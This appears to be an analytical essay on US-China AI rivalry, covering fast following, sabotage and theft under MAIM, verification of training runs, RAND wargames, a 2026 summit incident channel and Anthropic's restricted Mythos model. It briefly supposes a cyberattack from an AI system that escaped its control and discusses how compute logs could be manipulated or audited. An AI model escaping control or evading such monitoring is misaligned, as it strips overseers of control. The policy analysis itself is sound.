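On the lowest estimate, a country eight months behind could match the leader's earlier model with less than a third of the compute. This helps a country with fewer chips if it learns the new methods, by reading about them, hiring people who know them, stealing them or working them out itself. Export controls can limit its access to chips more easily than its access to these methods.

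Falling costs let a follower reach the position the leader held some months ago, but not catch up, because the leader keeps advancing. Fast following therefore makes a permanent monopoly unlikely without ruling out a dangerous lead of a few months. If progress stays at roughly its present pace, the leader would have about eight months to turn AGI into overwhelming military power, much less time than new weapons usually take. But an intelligence explosion could give the leader a far larger advantage from the same eight months, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* in reply to critics who cite the small gap between the two countries.

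Theft could shorten the lead further. A trained model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. A commenter on their article, defending MAIM, counts such theft as a kind of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. Theft would also be less provocative than destroying anything.

### What sabotage could achieve

AI development currently has weak points, including large, exposed data centres and lax security. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful country could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time away from improving AI.

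It is less clear that an attack would stop a project. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If they find interference, they can go back to an earlier saved version and lose only the work since then. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment run by different companies, and operators could cut the power once they noticed the attack. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

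Spreading the work over several sites also makes it harder for an attack to stop a project completely. Suppose a project has five equal sites, and an attack on each has an independent 70 percent chance of disabling it. The chance of disabling all five is about 17 percent. On average, the project would keep 30 percent of its computing power while its owners rebuilt the rest. Training a model across distant sites is somewhat less efficient, but a government that expected an attack might accept that. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined state could put military projects underground.

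In Tadepalli's formula, an attack that destroyed 70 percent of a project's compute would slow progress by only about 42 percent if humans did all the research. If AI systems did the research on the same chips, the attack would also remove 70 percent of the researchers, and progress would slow by the full 70 percent. Physical sabotage may therefore do more damage to an automated project than to today's laboratories. This supports MAIM's focus on fully automated research, although by then the AI systems might also be helping to defend the project.

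The damage also has to last. If a follower were eight months behind and each attempt at sabotage had a 70 percent chance of delaying the leader by three months, the follower would need about four attempts on average to catch up, assuming the leader neither improved its security nor retaliated in kind. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even bombing halted AI development. War games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well sabotage works, but Iran's nuclear programme also continued after Stuxnet.

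Sabotage becomes much less useful once a model is finished. Its owner can quickly copy it to other sites, and destroying the data centre that trained it would not remove the copies or the knowledge of how to train another. An attacker would then have to destroy enough chips to keep the model from running at scale. Sabotage is most useful before or during training, when evidence that the model will be dangerous is weakest.

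### Which criticisms of MAIM survive

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as visible attacks, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation, and argue that MAIM has none of them in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can tell who is responsible. Their reply mostly succeeds, since MAIM can differ from nuclear deterrence and still work. A missing feature is an objection to MAIM only if deterrence by sabotage depends on that feature.

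In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Their answer would be persuasive if everyone agreed that a project was such a bid, but the owner would probably call it commercial, and other governments would have no reliable way to tell whether the owner or its accusers were right.

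The criticism about red lines is more damaging. Like Delaney, Abecassis warns that a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, since AI's contribution to research will grow gradually. A red line at fully automated research would also leave very little time before the country gained a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid.

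In their example of a nationwide power grid failure, everyone would know that the grid had failed, and only the response would be in doubt. But a government that threatened to punish automated AI research might not know whether it had happened. Vague threats can still make a rival more cautious, but they give the government making them no basis for deciding when to carry them out.

Abecassis also finds the inspection plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when its threat applies. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with ordinary spying and add verification later. That could solve the problem if spying were good enough at the start, which is more plausible for China watching the United States than for the United States watching China.

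Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the facts about observability in Arnold's essay. They agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create these problems, but it still has to work despite them, and American or Chinese officials could still misread a rival's project. Arnold's objection has become stronger since they replied, because Anthropic's figures show that outsiders misjudged even the compute behind well-known models.

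Rehman and colleagues also object that a state threatened only with the loss of its project has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even sabotage that fails to deter can slow a project, push developers towards less dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. A country that continued despite repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then consider harsher measures. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but a weaker defence of stable deterrence, because it relies on escalation when sabotage alone does not deter.

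Wildeford and Delaney also object that a state could deter the sabotage itself, which Hendrycks and Khoja do not really answer. American policy has left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and China would have to take that into account before attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as proof that vague threats work. If the policy works as well as they think, it also protects American AI projects from the attacks that MAIM requires. It might not deter small covert attacks, but those are the least likely to stop a project.

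So the remaining criticisms are that sabotage would be hard to time, might not delay a rival for long enough and could provoke retaliation. A frightened government might still try it, even on poor evidence and with little hope of lasting success.

### What verification could add

Monitoring by agreement could give both sides better information than spying does, at less risk. Daley considers a limited agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint body check the records. Neither country would have to slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing and be less likely to mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance.

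The history of arms control suggests that governments negotiating an agreement on AI would have to make a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could tolerate. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Opponents of an AI agreement could always point to some remaining way to cheat.

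Inspections can also expose secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe warn. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and the work itself. The answers could reveal how a company trains its models, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for war. AI adds to this risk because the tools that help inspectors catch cheating also help them extract secrets from harmless records. A country that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and gives it a reason to ask for more access. Anthropic did this in a mild form when it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, even though it had agreed to let METR in.

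Technology may ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Daley wants any monitoring system to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors kept. No one has yet shown that this would work against a determined state. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, says the research field is at a very early stage and short of people and money.

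More modest systems could come sooner. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log what they use their chips for. They think basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Audited logs could reveal a shift of chips from serving customers to research, which satellites cannot detect. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes from the arms-control record that AI verification is most feasible if it starts with less intrusive measures. Such measures would be easier to agree on but would leave more room for the kind of project each side fears most.

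Any threshold would also need frequent revision. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an agreement covering training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have to lower its threshold to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later to catch models of the same ability. More of a model's ability may also come from computation after training. Experts spent two decades designing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and AI negotiators would have to test and update their methods far faster. Detection would also have to be fast, because once the owner of a forbidden training run has copied the model, there is little left to prevent.

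Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. Today, the evidence on fast following gives both governments some reason to expect any lead to be short-lived. But a government that expected an intelligence explosion to put it permanently ahead would lose its advantage by warning its rival, so it would have little reason to sign.

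## What leaders believe about AGI and how they have acted

How long a government expects an AI lead to last partly determines whether it would agree to warn its rival of a breakthrough. Few outsiders can know what leaders in Washington and Beijing expect, but crisis exercises, public statements and their governments' actions give some clues. Leaders need stronger beliefs about AGI to start a preventive war than to join a race, and much of the evidence concerns the weaker beliefs needed to join a race.

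### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots exercise six times. Players act as members of the Principals Committee, the senior group in the US National Security Council that recommends policy to the president. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks for direct government support.

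The players therefore face two different power shifts. At first, China seems about to overtake the United States. Later, the United States may already be ahead, with China less than a year behind if both claims are true. Burdette and Demelash think a state in the second position is more likely to start a preventive war than one in the first.

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Their estimates of the advantage's size also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

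Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This roughly matches the predictions of RAND's formal models of the race, in which governments have a reason to cooperate only if they fear the technology as well as each other.

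"Aggressive" actions can be nonviolent, and many of the players' proposals were ways of racing, such as investing more capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The exercise is therefore better evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage leads to racing than that it leads to war.

The players also had to decide whether to believe what they were told, since China might not be able to reach AGI in a year and the company might be exaggerating. How much time they thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country's advantage would last, which a government would also need to know under the theories of preventive war.

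### What exercises can and cannot show

Two Moonshots is part of a larger series. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team ran 52 two-hour exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours playing. That is about 13 or 14 people per exercise, so six runs of Two Moonshots would have involved roughly 80.

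Running the same scenario with different people separates the effect of the facts from the effect of the players' beliefs. If everyone receives the same intelligence report but some want a race and others want a deal, the report alone cannot explain the difference. This supports Karl Mueller's view that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter a great deal.

A link between expecting a decisive advantage from AGI and recommending tough policies towards China does not prove that the belief caused the recommendation. Someone who already favoured such policies might be quicker to accept that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. A better test would be to tell half of the groups, chosen at random, that experts expected the lead to last, and the other half that it would disappear within a year.

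Girven describes the game's aim as preparedness, not prediction. The players know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they have two hours to deal with problems that a real government might debate for weeks. They also start with a warning that China is racing to reach AGI by a certain date. A real president would probably have weaker evidence and might spend most of the crisis arguing about whether China was racing at all.

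The players take American roles, so we can learn little about Beijing from their choices. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyber exercise in which an AI agent played China. The agent first tried to disrupt the contractors that supply the American military, then turned to corrupting the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. An exercise like this can help American planners find weak points, but an AI agent's moves are not evidence of what Chinese leaders would do, particularly in a crisis over AGI.

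*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, because nothing happens. Exercises have an advantage over history here, because researchers can hear players propose an attack, argue about it and drop it. With real governments, researchers may have to wait decades for the documents, as they did to learn how seriously Kennedy had considered attacking China's nuclear programme.

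### Whether Beijing sees AGI as a decisive prize

Chorev and Predd (2025) write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that both Washington and Beijing have made global AI leadership a strategic imperative, and that leading companies in both countries are racing to AGI. Both claims could be true even if the Chinese government does not expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others. A government might want to lead in AI for economic growth, better weapons or prestige, and a company might pursue AGI without its government sharing that goal.

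China's published plans emphasize wide use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan that set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, had called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, but that phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. These documents are consistent with a government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth, though they cannot rule out a secret AGI programme.

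A paper from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that AI has major economic and military implications and that "No major power wants to fall behind." It adds that AI could cause dangers that no country can manage alone, for example in cyber operations, biological research and autonomous weapons. It therefore says AI safety should be on the agenda when Chinese and American leaders meet.

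That is a reason to compete and to talk, but it is very different from the fear that an American AGI would leave China at the mercy of its enemies. The paper is also weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. Scholars wrote it in English, and they may have wanted to reassure foreign readers.

Rendall and colleagues say that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States, though they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. The work they cite includes *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues whose subtitle describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China "AI Race". They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions could help Meta as well as the United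 States, so the statement may be better evidence of a company's interests than of the likelihood of a Chinese AGI.

Public statements may exaggerate the American role in the race to AGI. American officials and executives argue about strategy in public much more than Chinese officials do, so there would be more public talk of a race in the United States even if leaders in both countries thought alike. China would also have a reason to play down its interest in AGI if it feared tighter export controls or sabotage.

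Chinese leaders who do not see AGI as a decisive prize may change their minds if powerful Americans keep describing it as one, or if they read headlines about bombing like those that followed the CNAS report. Even without accepting every American claim about AGI, they might change their minds if they concluded that American leaders believed the claims and would act on them.

### What Trump has said about winning

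Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Like much American talk of a race, the slogan does not mention AGI or what the loser would lose, though it sounds like belief in a decisive advantage.

Another of the president's statements suggests confidence rather than fear: "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." A leader who expects the lead to last sees neither a window of vulnerability nor a closing window of opportunity. That belief could support a race to stay ahead, but it gives no reason for a preventive attack unless evidence appears that China is catching up.

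At the time of Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasted Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's more measured view that AI must develop under human control. Trump's emphasis on winning is close to the view of the Two Moonshots players who wanted to race or hold China back. But he also agreed at the summit to a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, which is closer to what the players who wanted an understanding with Beijing favored. His public statements do not show which concern would guide him in a crisis.

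Those statements may also be a poor guide to what American leaders would believe in a crisis. Chorev and Predd point out that the September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine did much the same to Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. A convincing demonstration of AGI could change a government's priorities just as quickly.

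### The September dialogue and the incident channel

American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November.

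The United States and China described their AI dialogue in different words. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two presidents agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But in the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and referred to AI throughout.

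Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general because he disliked the word "AI". The dialogue's American name is therefore not evidence that either president expects AI to become far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or that they have discussed what would happen if one country built such AI first.

Beijing welcomed the arrangement and spoke favourably of dialogue with the United States soon after the summit, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This is limited evidence of what China believes about AGI, because several beliefs could lead it to want talks. If it expected the American lead to grow, it would have a reason to seek a settlement early. If it believed it was catching up, talks could help it avoid a confrontation in the meantime. If it thought AGI was hype, it might still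 want help with ordinary accidents and misuse.

AI was also only one subject at the summit. The leaders discussed trade and the war in Iran, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, and each side offered better tariff treatment on $30 billion of the other's "non-sensitive" goods. If the two governments had expected AI to let one of them dominate the other within a few years, they would probably have given it higher priority. The limit to "non-sensitive" goods suggests that neither was ready to open trade in the technology that worried it most.

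The incident channel could help prevent a mistake from starting a war. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about a 2026 case in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

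The danger in that case came from a false report about a much more familiar threat, not from fear that China would get AGI first. The planned interception would still have been preventive, because it was meant to stop a future nuclear capability. The case suggests that officials may prepare to use force on poor evidence when they think the threat is serious and they have little time to act. A false report about a rival's AI project could be harder to check, since there would be no ship to search.

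A channel would let one government ask the other about such a report before acting. It could also let a government explain that a cyberattack was an accident, or came from a system that had escaped its control. It would help much less with the commitment problem, because an American official who used it to promise restraint could not bind a later president. A denial would also carry little weight if the official giving it had a good reason to lie.

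Xi called for human control of AI at the time of the summit. This would address a real danger, but either country could still build AGI first or use it to design weapons, even if a human had to approve every use of those weapons. The September talks are better evidence that both governments think AI's risks are worth discussing than that they see AI as a threat to the balance of power.

Agreements to talk are also weak evidence that leaders would accept limits, because leaders give up almost nothing by talking. A declared limit on large training runs, with inspections, would mean giving up some secrecy and perhaps some speed. If the United States and China accepted such a limit, it would suggest that they valued restraint more than the chance to win.

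### Claude Mythos Preview as a small test

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. For a short time, an American company openly held a capability that it considered too dangerous for general release. This resembles, on a small scale, the situation the theories describe, because China could see that an American company claimed an important lead but could not know how the US government might benefit from it.

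By June, Anthropic had released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that, according to most assessments, China already has similar capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year. A Chinese official who agreed with those assessments would have had good reason to develop China's own models and fix vulnerable software, but little reason to risk a war over an advantage that would soon disappear.

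In the months that followed, Beijing's best-documented dealings with Washington on AI were the September talks. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while American companies were still ahead, which fits the view that governments respond to a limited AI lead with competition and diplomacy. But the official accounts do not link the talks to Mythos, and China might have agreed to them anyway. It might also have responded to Mythos with espionage or better cyber defences that it did not announce.

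The case is a weak test of the theories because neither clearly predicts that China would attack. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI will overcome nuclear deterrence, would not expect China to attack over a hacking tool. Miles Brundage, who thinks a state might attack if it feared losing its deterrent, would not necessarily expect it either, because China had no clear reason to think Mythos was about to make its nuclear forces useless. Anthropic also announced the model after building it, when sabotage could no longer stop its development.

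One calm response from Chinese leaders to a model like Mythos is only weak evidence that they do not see an American AI lead as a grave threat. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that they do or do not see it that way. Suppose also that the chance of a visibly hostile response is 20 percent if they feel gravely threatened and 5 percent otherwise. Seeing no such response should lower the estimate that they feel gravely threatened from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

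A stronger test would involve a capability that threatened something China could not quickly replace or protect. For example, if an American company announced that its AI could reliably track submarines, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to believe the claim and estimate how long they had before the US Navy could use the AI.
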